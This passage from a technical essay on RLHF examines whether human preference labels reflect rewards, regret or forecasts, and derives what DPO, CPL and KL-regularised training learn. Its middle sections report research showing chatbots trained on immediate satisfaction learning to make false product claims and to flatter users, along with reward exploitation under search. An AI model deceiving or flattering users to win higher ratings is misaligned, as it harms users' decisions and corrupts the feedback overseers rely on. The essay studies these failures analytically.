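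Ordinary preference data cannot show which of the two accounts is correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that most RLHF for language models concerns single-step decisions, where the differences between preference models effectively disappear. The accounts can differ in longer conversations, but nobody knows the true rewards there. If labellers favour a clarifying question, a defender of the reward reading can reply that the labellers found the question rewarding in itself. The researchers could rule out such a reply in the delivery task because they had set the rewards.

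In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to use regret on language data. They argue that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead, and cite cognitive psychology research on both habits. Their method, RePO, trains a language model directly on comparisons and replaces the usual reward with regret.

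Unlike the regret in the delivery study, RePO's regret is V* minus the action value under the policy that wrote the response, so it also counts mistakes that this policy is likely to make later. For the assistant that asks again half the time even after the user has clarified, the first clarifying question is worth 0.8, and V* is 0.9. Without the KL penalty, RePO's regret for the question is 0.1, whereas the delivery study's regret is 0 because asking is the best action.

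Kim and colleagues compared RePO with several methods, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which also trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, and KTO, which is based on the theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 60.1 with RePO, 63.9 with KTO and 44.5 with DPO. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, a smaller Qwen3 model scored 80.5 with RePO, 79.7 with KTO and 77.3 with DPO.

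These results suggest that regret can be a useful training objective, but they are weak evidence about how people choose. KTO, which assumes a different theory of human judgement, performed about as well. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers made the preference pairs by marking correct solutions as better than incorrect ones. Nobody judged those solutions by regret, so RePO's gain over DPO there must have come from something other than a more accurate model of the labeller.

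## The view that the score is a forecast of consequences

A labeller who prefers one response to another may be predicting what each will lead to. The score then depends on both what the labeller wants and what the labeller believes will happen, and the choice alone does not show how much each contributed. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but it observes the same choice in both.

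Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, describes the method in terms of forecasts. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he writes that the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI have people evaluate a model's actions by "how much we expect to like their consequences". Developers then train the model to produce actions that people rate highly. He gives the difficulty of evaluating consequences as one reason these strategies may fail. This describes what evaluators are supposed to do, so it is only weak evidence of what contractors do when they compare two chatbot answers.

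A forecast can differ from the optimal advantage because it uses the labeller's own beliefs, which may be wrong. In the example of the ambiguous question, guessing has a reward of 0.5, while asking has a reward of −0.1 and leads to an answer worth 1.0. A labeller who expects the user to reply values asking at 0.9 and picks it about 60% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose another labeller has the same goals but thinks half the users give up when a chatbot answers them with a question. Asking is then worth −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.4, and this labeller picks it about 48% of the time. A developer cannot tell from these choices whether the second labeller finds questions annoying or expects users to leave.

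### Rewards so far plus a forecast

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, turn this idea into a model of how people compare segments of behaviour. They propose that people judge a segment by its *bootstrapped return*:

bootstrapped return = sum of rewards in the segment + V(end)

V(end) is the return the labeller expects after the segment ends. This expectation need not be accurate or assume ideal behaviour. As in the other accounts, the probability that the labeller prefers one segment to the other is the logistic function of the difference between their totals. When the segment is a single response, its total is the response's own reward plus the expected value of the conversation it leads to. This total is an action value (Q) calculated from the labeller's beliefs.

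In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. One segment takes one step left, and the other takes two steps towards the treasure. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial-return account favours the step left. A person who thinks the left side is a dead end will probably prefer the two steps towards the treasure. But a person who believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right may prefer the step left, because it brings the robot close to the treasure.

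Suppose the person wrongly thinks the grid wraps around. A developer who assumes that people choose by regret, and that this person knows the grid, can explain the preference only by inferring a large reward at the left edge. Assuming bootstrapped return instead, the developer can explain the preference by a high V at the left edge and still learn that the person only wants the treasure.

A developer can separate the two quantities because V(end) cancels when two segments end in the same state, so the choice between them depends only on the rewards inside. Once the developer has worked out those rewards, they can infer what people expect to happen next from choices between segments with different endings.

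Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this. They assume that some reward function describes people's preferences between endless futures, and that people prefer whichever segment they imagine leads to the better future. They also assume that the effect of the starting point eventually fades in these imagined futures. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together explain all of a person's preferences between segments, that reward function expresses the person's true goals, even if the imagined futures are wrong.

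They also simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5-by-5 grid. Only one believed the robot could pass through walls and emerge on the other side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the forecasts were large relative to the rewards, and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

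The next table gives their results on whether a developer with unlimited data would recover the person's goals. The results for choices based on regret assume that the developer knows how the environment works.

| How people choose | Developer assumes partial return | Developer assumes regret | Developer assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct | Only if their beliefs are correct |
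| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions because it does at least as well as the others in every row. This is partly because it includes partial return as the special case where V(end) is always zero. But these results come from mathematical models of people. The study did not test whether real people choose by bootstrapped return, whereas the delivery study did test this for regret.

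Other researchers make different assumptions about what evaluators believe. In *SP3O*, evaluators only need to understand what the policy they are watching would do next, which they may be able to work out from the segment. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that a developer who fully knows how an evaluator forms beliefs can infer the evaluator's goals from the feedback, up to an ambiguity that disappears in some cases. Marklund and Van Roy do not need to know the beliefs in advance, but they need comparisons varied enough to reveal them.

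Ordinary preference data for language models lacks that variety. Two different responses to a prompt always produce two different conversations, so the forecasts never cancel. A developer learns only the difference in the total from each comparison, and cannot tell how much of it comes from the response itself and how much from what the labeller expects to happen next. Comparisons of finished conversations would help, because V is zero once a conversation has ended.

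### How a value is learned as a reward

If labellers include a forecast in their choices and developers train a reward model in the usual way, the forecast ends up in the score. Marklund and colleagues prove this for comparisons of single steps.

They assume that the reward depends only on the state. In each comparison, both options start in the same state and take one step, to two different states. A person who judges by bootstrapped return adds the reward of the starting state to the value of the state that follows. The starting reward is the same for both options, so it cancels:

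P(first preferred) = σ(V(first new state) − V(second new state))

The standard method explains the same choice by adding up the estimated rewards of the states shown, including the last. The starting state cancels here too:

P(first preferred) = σ(estimated reward of first new state − estimated reward of second new state)

As with choices based on regret, training on unlimited data makes the two probabilities match, so the difference in estimated rewards equals the difference in values.

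This determines the difference between any two states that people compare directly. If they compare state A with B, and B with C, the difference between A and C follows by addition. The theorem's second assumption is that such chains connect all the states, so the estimated reward equals V everywhere, apart from a single added constant.

The first assumption is not very restrictive for language models, because the text so far already contains the response. We can assign a response's own reward to the conversation it creates, and the value of that conversation is then the action value of the response, as earlier sections used the term. The second assumption fails for ordinary preference data, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. The paper's appendix has a more general version of the theorem that covers this case. It applies to any states that are connected to each other,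 so it allows a different constant for each prompt, as the Bradley-Terry loss always does.

In the example, a reward model trained on the first labeller's choices would score the clarifying question 0.4 above the guess, and one trained on the second labeller's choices would score it 0.1 below. Both scores would match what the labellers expected. The theorem holds for any V, including a mistaken one, so more data would not correct the second labeller's pessimism about users.

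When people compare longer segments, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of recovering V exactly. Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments, mixing even a little value into the reward can lead to very bad behaviour when an agent adds up the scores over many steps.

The theorem assumes that people forecast, so it does not show that they do. Marklund and colleagues cite some evidence for this assumption from video games. In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. These rewards tended to be high where a player could expect points soon, even if the game had not awarded any yet. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, the learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there. The evaluators had apparently approved of climbing the ladder because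 it led to the key.

### Rating a chatbot before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models that learn from forecasts with ones that learn from outcomes. In its three advice tasks, a chatbot helped a customer choose a product, a restaurant or an online course. The customer had three options, each with a price and eight features. Some features were unspecified, but the chatbot could see all the other details. The customer could not see the features or, in some versions, the prices.

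The customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and in some versions also wanted the cheapest option that met it. The researchers could therefore calculate a true utility for each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying something that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable option scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the other about 0.77.

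Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and supplied 11,000 comparisons for each task. With *immediate feedback*, it read conversations with two shops' chatbots and picked the more satisfactory service. With *partial hindsight*, it compared the services only after deciding what to buy and finding out whether the purchase met the requirement. The researchers then trained smaller Llama models on each kind of feedback, using PPO or DPO.

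As the chatbots trained on immediate feedback, user satisfaction rose and true utility fell. On a scale from −1 to 1, the Llama-2 shopping assistant trained with PPO on immediate feedback ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 and a true utility of −0.71. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was 0.18. DPO gave a similar result, with a utility of −0.51 after immediate feedback and 0.18 after hindsight. The results for restaurant and course advice followed the same pattern.

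The chatbots had learned to make false claims. In one test, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the information it had didn't give that television's resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model, which did have 8K resolution.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025), counted such claims for a Llama-3 model. Before training on immediate satisfaction, the model said that a product had the desired feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and in 11.8% of cases where it knew the product lacked the feature. After training, the rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These estimates suggested that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, but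 not much more confused about the products.

The RLHS paper then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person had a shopping requirement, asked a chatbot about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the item met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The paper used the returns to measure regret, in the everyday sense.

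| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with true utility.

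The fall in ratings from 3.74 to 2.65 is the best evidence in this study that people's judgements contain a forecast. The conversation did not change between the two ratings, so the first must have depended on something that people believed and later found to be false. Defenders of the reward reading can reply that people were rating the answer's accuracy both times and were mistaken about it at first. The television lacked 8K resolution when the chatbot recommended it, so the outcome revealed an existing fault in the response as well as a bad consequence. A cleaner test would compare truthful responses that differ only in their consequences, such as a guess and a clarifying question.

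The training results also depend on a simulated customer. The researchers compared it with people in ten scenarios, with 30 participants for each. Its choice of shop matched the majority's every time, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is good agreement for a simple shopping task, but it does not show that a language model can stand in for people whose decisions take months to have their effects.

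### Why an outcome is harder to sway

A response can change its evaluator's beliefs. If the score depends on those beliefs, a language model can raise it either by giving advice that leads to a better outcome or by making the evaluator more optimistic about the same outcome. For example, a model recommending a television will often find it easier to say that one has 8K resolution than to find one that does.

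A chatbot has less room to distort feedback that is based on an observed outcome. In *RLHS*, the conversation can affect what the customer buys but not what the product turns out to be. *RLHS* recommends keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt so that the simulator cannot pick up false claims from it. The simulator's predictions may still be wrong, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort them. When the small Llama-2 model simulated outcomes in place of the 70-billion-parameter model, utility after PPO was still positive, at 0.12.

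Liang and colleagues also calculate how far ahead evaluators need to see. If an evaluator observes N steps of consequences, the difference between two options can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward) / (1 − γ)

For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.5, the largest possible error is 1 with no hindsight and 0.125 after three steps of hindsight. The error shrinks much more slowly when γ is close to 1, so evaluators would have to wait a long time to judge advice whose effects mostly come much later.

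Hindsight also doesn't correct for information the evaluator never sees. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and learned that the racks were adjustable, but had no way to discover the cheaper option.

Even when trained with hindsight, a reward model that reads only the conversation has to make a forecast, because a new response has no outcome yet. But it learns this forecast from what happened to earlier customers instead of from what they expected, so its score is closer to a value estimate in the usual reinforcement learning sense.

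OpenAI had a related problem in 2025 and withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT overly flattering. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight.

### Do labellers make forecasts at all?

Developers can tell labellers to ignore consequences. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), for example, instructs them to rate helpfulness only by the quality, clarity and completeness of the information, and to disregard any potential harm. If labellers follow such rules, their scores should be closer to rewards for the text itself.

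But the same guidelines keep another kind of consequence, because labellers must also judge how effectively the response solves the problem, and they usually have to predict that. Asking for accuracy doesn't remove the difficulty either. The satisfaction scale in *RLHS* reserved its top rating for clear, accurate and highly helpful information, but the simulated customers still gave very high ratings to chatbots that misled them, because they could not check the claims.

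Another reply is that for many prompts, such as requests for a summary or a translation, a labeller can't foresee any consequences of the responses. The forecast is then about the same for both responses and cancels out, so the difference between their scores reflects only the responses' own rewards. This is a good reason to limit the forecast reading to cases where the labeller has some idea of what will happen next.

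People may also ignore consequences they could have considered. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one. They were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Feeling understood is a benefit of the conversation itself, so these choices look more like responses to a reward than forecasts.

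*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that people also rated flattering advice as better. In one experiment, 804 people read a chatbot's response to an imaginary dispute, and in another, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Both groups rated the quality of flattering responses about 9% higher than that of other responses. But flattery made people less willing to repair the relationship, by 28% in the first experiment and 10% in the second.

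These were stated intentions, so the study does not show whether any relationships suffered. If any did, people may have wrongly expected the advice to help, or they may have enjoyed being told they were right without thinking about the consequences. The ratings alone do not show whether people made a mistaken forecast or rewarded the conversation itself, and a reward model trained on them would favour flattery either way.

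## What KL-regularised training does with each reading

Developers train on the scores in the same way whatever the labellers had in mind. Training maximises the language model's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model. This problem has an exact solution, so we can calculate what the model learns if the score is a reward, an advantage or a forecast.

### The exact solution for one response

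For a given prompt, the best policy gives each response the probability

optimal probability = reference probability × e^(score/β) / Z

Z is the sum of reference probability × e^(score/β) over all possible responses. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange:

score = β log(optimal probability / reference probability) + β log Z

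Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy p,

average score − β × KL(p ‖ reference) = β log Z − β × KL(p ‖ optimal)

The first term on the right does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when p is the optimal policy and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. Brown and colleagues derive the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for optimising under a constraint. Z is a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible to compute, so developers approach the solution through gradual updates.

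Z disappears if we compare two responses:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((score of A − score of B)/β)

The trained policy depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies each e^(score/β) and Z by the same factor, so the constant cancels, as it does in the Bradley-Terry loss. Q* and A* differ only by such a constant, so training on either produces the same policy. A developer who trains one response at a time doesn't need to know which of the two the score is.

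The scale of the scores affects the trained model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, and makes the model favour high-scoring responses more strongly. The scale fitted from comparisons depends on how consistently the labellers choose. If labellers with the same goals choose more erratically, the fitted scores lie closer together, and the same β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model.

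### The clarifying question after training

In the example of the ambiguous question, suppose the reference model is equally likely to guess or ask, and β is 0.2. If the score is the immediate reward, guessing scores 0.6 higher than asking. The odds of guessing become e^(0.6/0.2) = e³, or about 20 to 1, so the trained model guesses about 95% of the time. If the score is Q* or A*, asking scores 0.4 higher. The odds of asking become e^(0.4/0.2) = e², or about 7.4 to 1, so the model asks about 88% of the time.

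Training exaggerates the labellers' preferences. Labellers who judged by reward chose the guess only 65% of the time, and those who judged by Q* or A* chose the question only 60% of the time. With this reference model, a β of 1 would reproduce those percentages, and any smaller β makes the model choose the preferred response more often than the labellers did.

The table adds two scores. One is the forecast of the pessimistic labeller who expected half the users to leave when asked a question. The other is the reference model's Q, which accounts for this model asking again half the time even after the user has clarified. The last column gives the average total reward for the conversation, assuming users always reply and developers use the same kind of score in the clarified state.

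| What the score measures | Score for guessing | Score for asking | How often the model asks | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 50% | 0.65 |
| Immediate reward | 0.5 | −0.1 | 5% | 0.52 |
| Pessimistic labeller's forecast | 0.5 | 0.4 | 38% | 0.65 |
| Reference model's own Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Q* | 0.5 | 0.9 | 88% | 0.80 |
| A* | −0.4 | 0 | 88% | 0.80 |

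Training on immediate rewards makes the model worse. A developer watching the opening turn would see its average score rise from 0.20 to 0.47, while the total reward for the conversation falls from 0.65 to 0.52. The optimiser worked correctly in every row, and the differences come entirely from what the labels measured.

The same formula also gives a different result for each kind of score. If the scores are immediate rewards, the result is a short-sighted policy, which is right only if nothing follows the response.

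Training on the reference model's own Q performs one round of *policy improvement*, which shifts probability towards the actions estimated to turn out better under the current policy. Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy's action values, including KL penalties, are at least as high as the old policy's in every situation. A second round would need the new policy's Q, because asking for clarification is worth more to a model that has become better at answering clarified questions. A frozen reward model cannot supply that Q, since its scores still describe the old policy.

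Training on Q* or A* produces a softened version of the best policy. It takes the best action more often than the reference model does, but not always, and its probabilities still depend on the reference model's. If the reference model asked only 10% of the time, training on A* would raise this to about 45%, so the model would still guess more often than it asked. Because of the softening, the model trained on A* also asks again about 38% of the time in the clarified state, where doing so lowers the return by only 0.1.

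### Several turns

For a conversation, the exact solution has to account for KL penalties in later turns as well as later rewards. Write Qᵦ and Vᵦ for the action value and state value when those penalties count and the model behaves optimally from then on. Kim and colleagues give the equations that connect them:

Qᵦ(state, action) = reward + γ × average Vᵦ(next state)

Vᵦ(state) = β log of the reference model's average of e^(Qᵦ/β)

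optimal probability = reference probability × e^((Qᵦ − Vᵦ)/β)

The first two are *Bellman equations*, which define the value of a situation in terms of the values of the situations that can follow it. The third has the same form as the solution for one response, with Qᵦ in place of the score. Vᵦ is a soft maximum that approaches the value of the best action as β shrinks and the average value under the reference model as β grows.

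*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows how to solve the equations backwards for a model that can call a tool once. The last turn is a single-response problem, so its solution is already known. That solution gives Vᵦ for every state the tool's output could produce. Averaging Vᵦ over the possible outputs gives Qᵦ for the first turn, which can then be solved as a single-response problem too.

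In the example with no discounting, the clarified state has a Vᵦ of about 0.934, below the ordinary V* of 1.0, because the KL-regularised model will sometimes ask again and is penalised for moving away from the reference model. The Qᵦ of the first clarifying question is therefore 0.834 instead of 0.9, and the optimal policy asks about 84% of the time.

Training turn by turn on ordinary Q* scores gave 88%, so it does not quite solve the full problem. This training solves it only if the score equals Qᵦ, apart from a constant for each prompt. If the gap between the score and Qᵦ varied between two responses to the same prompt, the training formula would give them odds that differ from the optimal ones.

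Training on Q* causes only a small error here. On the full objective, with every KL penalty counted, the optimal policy achieves 0.730 and the policy trained on Q* achieves 0.725. The untrained model achieves 0.65, and the policy trained on immediate rewards achieves 0.41. We can't expect labellers to report Qᵦ exactly, because it depends on β, which the developers choose later. But Qᵦ approaches Q* as β shrinks, so when the penalty is weak, labellers who judge by Q* or A* give nearly the right scores.

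*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) calls it naive to adapt RLHF by treating each turn as a separate single-turn problem, and argues that conversations require planning ahead. That criticism is correct if labellers judge each turn by its immediate reward, but not if their judgements already take later turns into account.

### Learning the policy directly from comparisons

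Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the single-response solution to skip the reward model. The rearranged formula above expresses any score in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

score = β log(optimal probability / reference probability) + β log Z

A developer can therefore put the log-ratio of the model in training into the Bradley-Terry loss where the score would normally go:

loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio of chosen response − β × log-ratio of rejected response)

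The two responses share a prompt, so β log Z cancels and doesn't need to be calculated. Ordinary gradient descent on this loss trains the language model. The quantity β × log-ratio is the model's *implicit reward* for a response.

DPO's implicit reward has the form of an advantage, despite its name. For a single response, β log Z is the regularised state value of the prompt, so the implicit reward is the score minus that value. In the example, a model trained with DPO on choices that follow Q* would ask 88% of the time. Its implicit rewards are 0.2 × log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.11 for asking and 0.2 × log(0.12/0.5) ≈ −0.29 for guessing. They differ by 0.4, the same as the two Q* values.

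A regularised advantage is positive for any response that training has made more likely, whereas A* is 0 for the best action and never positive. The trained model's probabilities must add up to 1, which fixes the zero point of the regularised advantage. So unlike an ordinary reward model, DPO has no free constant for each prompt.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, use this fact to explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO. Averaged over the reference model's own outputs, the implicit reward is

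−β × KL(reference ‖ trained model)

The average implicit reward of the reference model's responses is zero before training and negative once the models differ. In the example, it is (0.11 − 0.29)/2 = −0.09. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Those responses are then typical of its output, so their average implicit reward also has to fall. Someone who treated implicit reward as a measure of quality might conclude that training was making good responses worse.

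### The same result for tokens

The derivation so far treats the response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it with each token as an action, no discounting, and a value of zero once the response is complete. The regularised Bellman equations still apply. The log-ratio for a token is now

β log(trained probability / reference probability) = Qᵦ − Vᵦ(text so far)

Adding a given token always produces the same longer text, so Qᵦ is simply the token's reward plus the value of that text:

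implicit reward = reward + Vᵦ(text with the token) − Vᵦ(text before it)

A token's implicit reward is its regularised advantage. If the only reward comes at the end of the response, the implicit reward of each earlier token is the change it makes to the expected outcome.

| Token | Reward | Vᵦ before | Vᵦ after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
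| Last | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The first token improves the response's prospects and the second slightly harms them. The implicit rewards add up to 0.6, which is the total reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.4. The values in between cancel because each is added once and subtracted once. Two complete responses to the same prompt have the same starting value, so it cancels when they are compared. The token version of DPO therefore has the same loss as the response version.

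This also means that DPO does not need data on how people would divide the reward among tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent the preferences produced by any token-level reward, because adding the change in a state value to each reward changes neither the optimal policy nor the comparisons of complete responses. With unlimited data, response totals determine the best probability for every token, but not how the underlying reward was distributed.

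The paper's subtitle, which calls a language model "secretly a Q-function", is slightly loose, since the log-ratio supplies only the advantage and Vᵦ is needed to turn it into an action value. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) states more exactly that any two of the optimal policy, its action values and its state values determine the third.

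Brown and colleagues turned this relationship into a training method, KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ). They added a state-value output to a language model and defined Q as β times the log-ratio plus that value. Training Q to predict returns therefore also changed the policy. With a 1-billion-parameter model, KLQ and PPO scored similarly on summarisation and dialogue. An AI judge tended to prefer KLQ's responses, but the test used only 32 prompts per dataset.

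The cancellation depends on the next state being certain. Xiong and colleagues show that when it is uncertain, the total reward for an exchange consists of the sum of the implicit rewards, the starting value, and a sum of luck terms. Each luck term is the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. For a model that solves mathematics problems with a code interpreter, these terms are zero when running the same code gives the same output, as it usually does. Xiong and colleagues used the resulting loss in repeated rounds of training and raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.5% to 83.9%.

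Users are less predictable. Suppose a clarifying question is equally likely to get a clear reply or a confused one, and the conversation is then worth 0.9 if the reply is clear and 0.3 if it is confused. The average is 0.6, so the luck term is 0.3 for a clear reply and −0.3 for a confused one. A labeller comparing finished conversations may prefer the one with the clear reply, and the summed loss would then credit the assistant's words for the user's clarity. Xiong and colleagues say that correcting this would require a separate value network, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

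### Contrastive Preference Learning

Rafailov and colleagues start with rewards and arrive at advantages. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) had already started with advantages, by assuming that people choose according to regret.

The method, CPL, applies to segments of behaviour in any sequential task. In the version of reinforcement learning that rewards a policy for being unpredictable, the optimal advantage is a constant times the logarithm of the action's probability:

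A* = α log(optimal probability)

Here α corresponds to β, and adding a reference model turns the logarithm into the log-ratio. Substituting this expression for the advantages in the regret account's formula gives a loss that compares the policy's summed log-probabilities on the two segments. There is no reward model or critic to train. Hejna and colleagues prove that, given unlimited choices from people who judge by regret, CPL recovers the optimal policy for their reward function. They also show that DPO is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both start from the same state.

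The two derivations make different assumptions about the labeller. DPO's loss follows from reward-based choices if both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end, because the intermediate values cancel. If the segments stop early, the summed log-ratios still contain the value of the final state, which a labeller who counted only the rewards inside the segment would have left out. CPL avoids this mismatch by assuming that the labeller included that value. A developer could therefore use the same loss on unfinished segments, but would have to accept the regret account to justify it.

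Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer, with segments of 64 steps. They generated the choices from the estimated regret of an expert policy. With numerical observations and one comparison per segment, CPL outperformed the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When the robots worked from images, CPL took 10.2 hours to train, compared with 16.5 hours for a method that learned a reward function first.

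These experiments show that CPL works when people choose as it assumes, but they can't show whether people do. A smaller test used 100 or 500 real human choices about simulated walking robots. CPL scored 109.1 on one dataset, against 88.6 for the reward-based method, but 48.3 against 71.6 on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the second dataset did not follow the regret account, because a single person labelled it using rules planned in advance. CPL also requires the developer to know the labeller's discount factor, which matters once segments last several steps.

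DPO and CPL measure advantages under ideal later behaviour, whereas Kim and colleagues' RePO also accounts for the later mistakes of the policy that produced the data. Kim and colleagues prove that Q under optimal later behaviour differs from Q under that policy by β times the total expected KL divergence between that policy and the optimal one over the later steps. In the example, the first clarifying question has a Qᵦ of 0.834 but a value of only 0.8 under the reference model, and the gap of 0.034 equals β times the expected divergence. RePO adds an estimate of this correction to the log-ratio.

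### Finding the tokens that earned the reward

If the token-level result holds in practice, a model trained only on comparisons of whole responses should have learned which tokens made a response good or bad. Rafailov and colleagues checked this in 2024 with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, someone was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers altered a correct summary so that the offer was $250,000 for a management position. The implicit rewards changed mainly for the tokens in the two errors and barely changed for the others.

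This illustration used a few examples, and Rafailov and colleagues called for a larger study. The examples also cannot distinguish an advantage from a simpler explanation, that the trained model had learned to assign low probability to false statements.

Their second experiment used *beam search*, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step. In theory, the log-probabilities of an optimally trained model include the value of what comes next, so searching for the most probable continuation is the same as searching for the highest combination of reward, reference log-probability and future value. Keeping five partial texts raised the model's win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as a sign that the search was exploiting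 errors in the learned reward. The improvement is weak evidence for the theory, since searching for more probable text can help a language model for other reasons.

Later researchers have found the token-level signal useful but imprecise. In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with DPO and used its log-ratios to choose the most important 30% of tokens in each response. Models with up to 16.8 times as many parameters, trained on only those tokens, outperformed models trained with competing methods. The log-ratios must therefore contain some information about which tokens matter, though Yang and colleagues note that the accuracy of the log-ratios depends on the quality of the preference data.

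*Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared DPO with a modified version called DPO-BMC. In its example, DPO-BMC gave higher rewards to decisive phrases such as "descending order" and penalised incorrect tokens in the losing response more effectively than DPO did. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards change during training. The overall ranking of tokens moved closer to its final form, but the overlap in the top 20% remained limited, so a developer who identified the most important tokens at an early checkpoint would miss many of those with the largest rewards in the finished model.

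Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a reason for this imprecision. Although the optimal policy gets every token right, the training data compares only whole responses. A model can fit those comparisons while giving nearly equal implicit rewards to a good opening and a bad one. Xiao and colleagues point out that comparing openings properly requires adding the value of the state each one leads to to its reward. Marklund and Van Roy call this sum the bootstrapped return.

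Since that value is unknown, they cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one and kept the original label. With DPO, this raised a Mistral model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 12.9% to 24.7%. For a stronger Llama model, the length-adjusted rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2%. The theory guarantees correct token advantages only at the optimum, and these gains suggest that ordinary DPO can stop well short of it. The accuracy of implicit rewards on unfinished text therefore has to be measured experimentally.

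The interpretation has become standard. In *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) call it the "implicit advantage view" of DPO and build on it to reduce false descriptions of images. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) suggests that models may learn which tokens deserve credit as a by-product of preference training.

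### If every language model is a Q-function

Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each token-level reward function corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, so any language model is optimal for some reward. A critic can fairly object that the result therefore establishes nothing about human preferences, since it also holds for models trained on random or reversed labels. With reversed labels, the model's log-ratios are correct advantages for a reward that favours bad answers. CPL's guarantee has the same limit, because it shows that the learned advantage is optimal for some reward function but doesn't specify whose.

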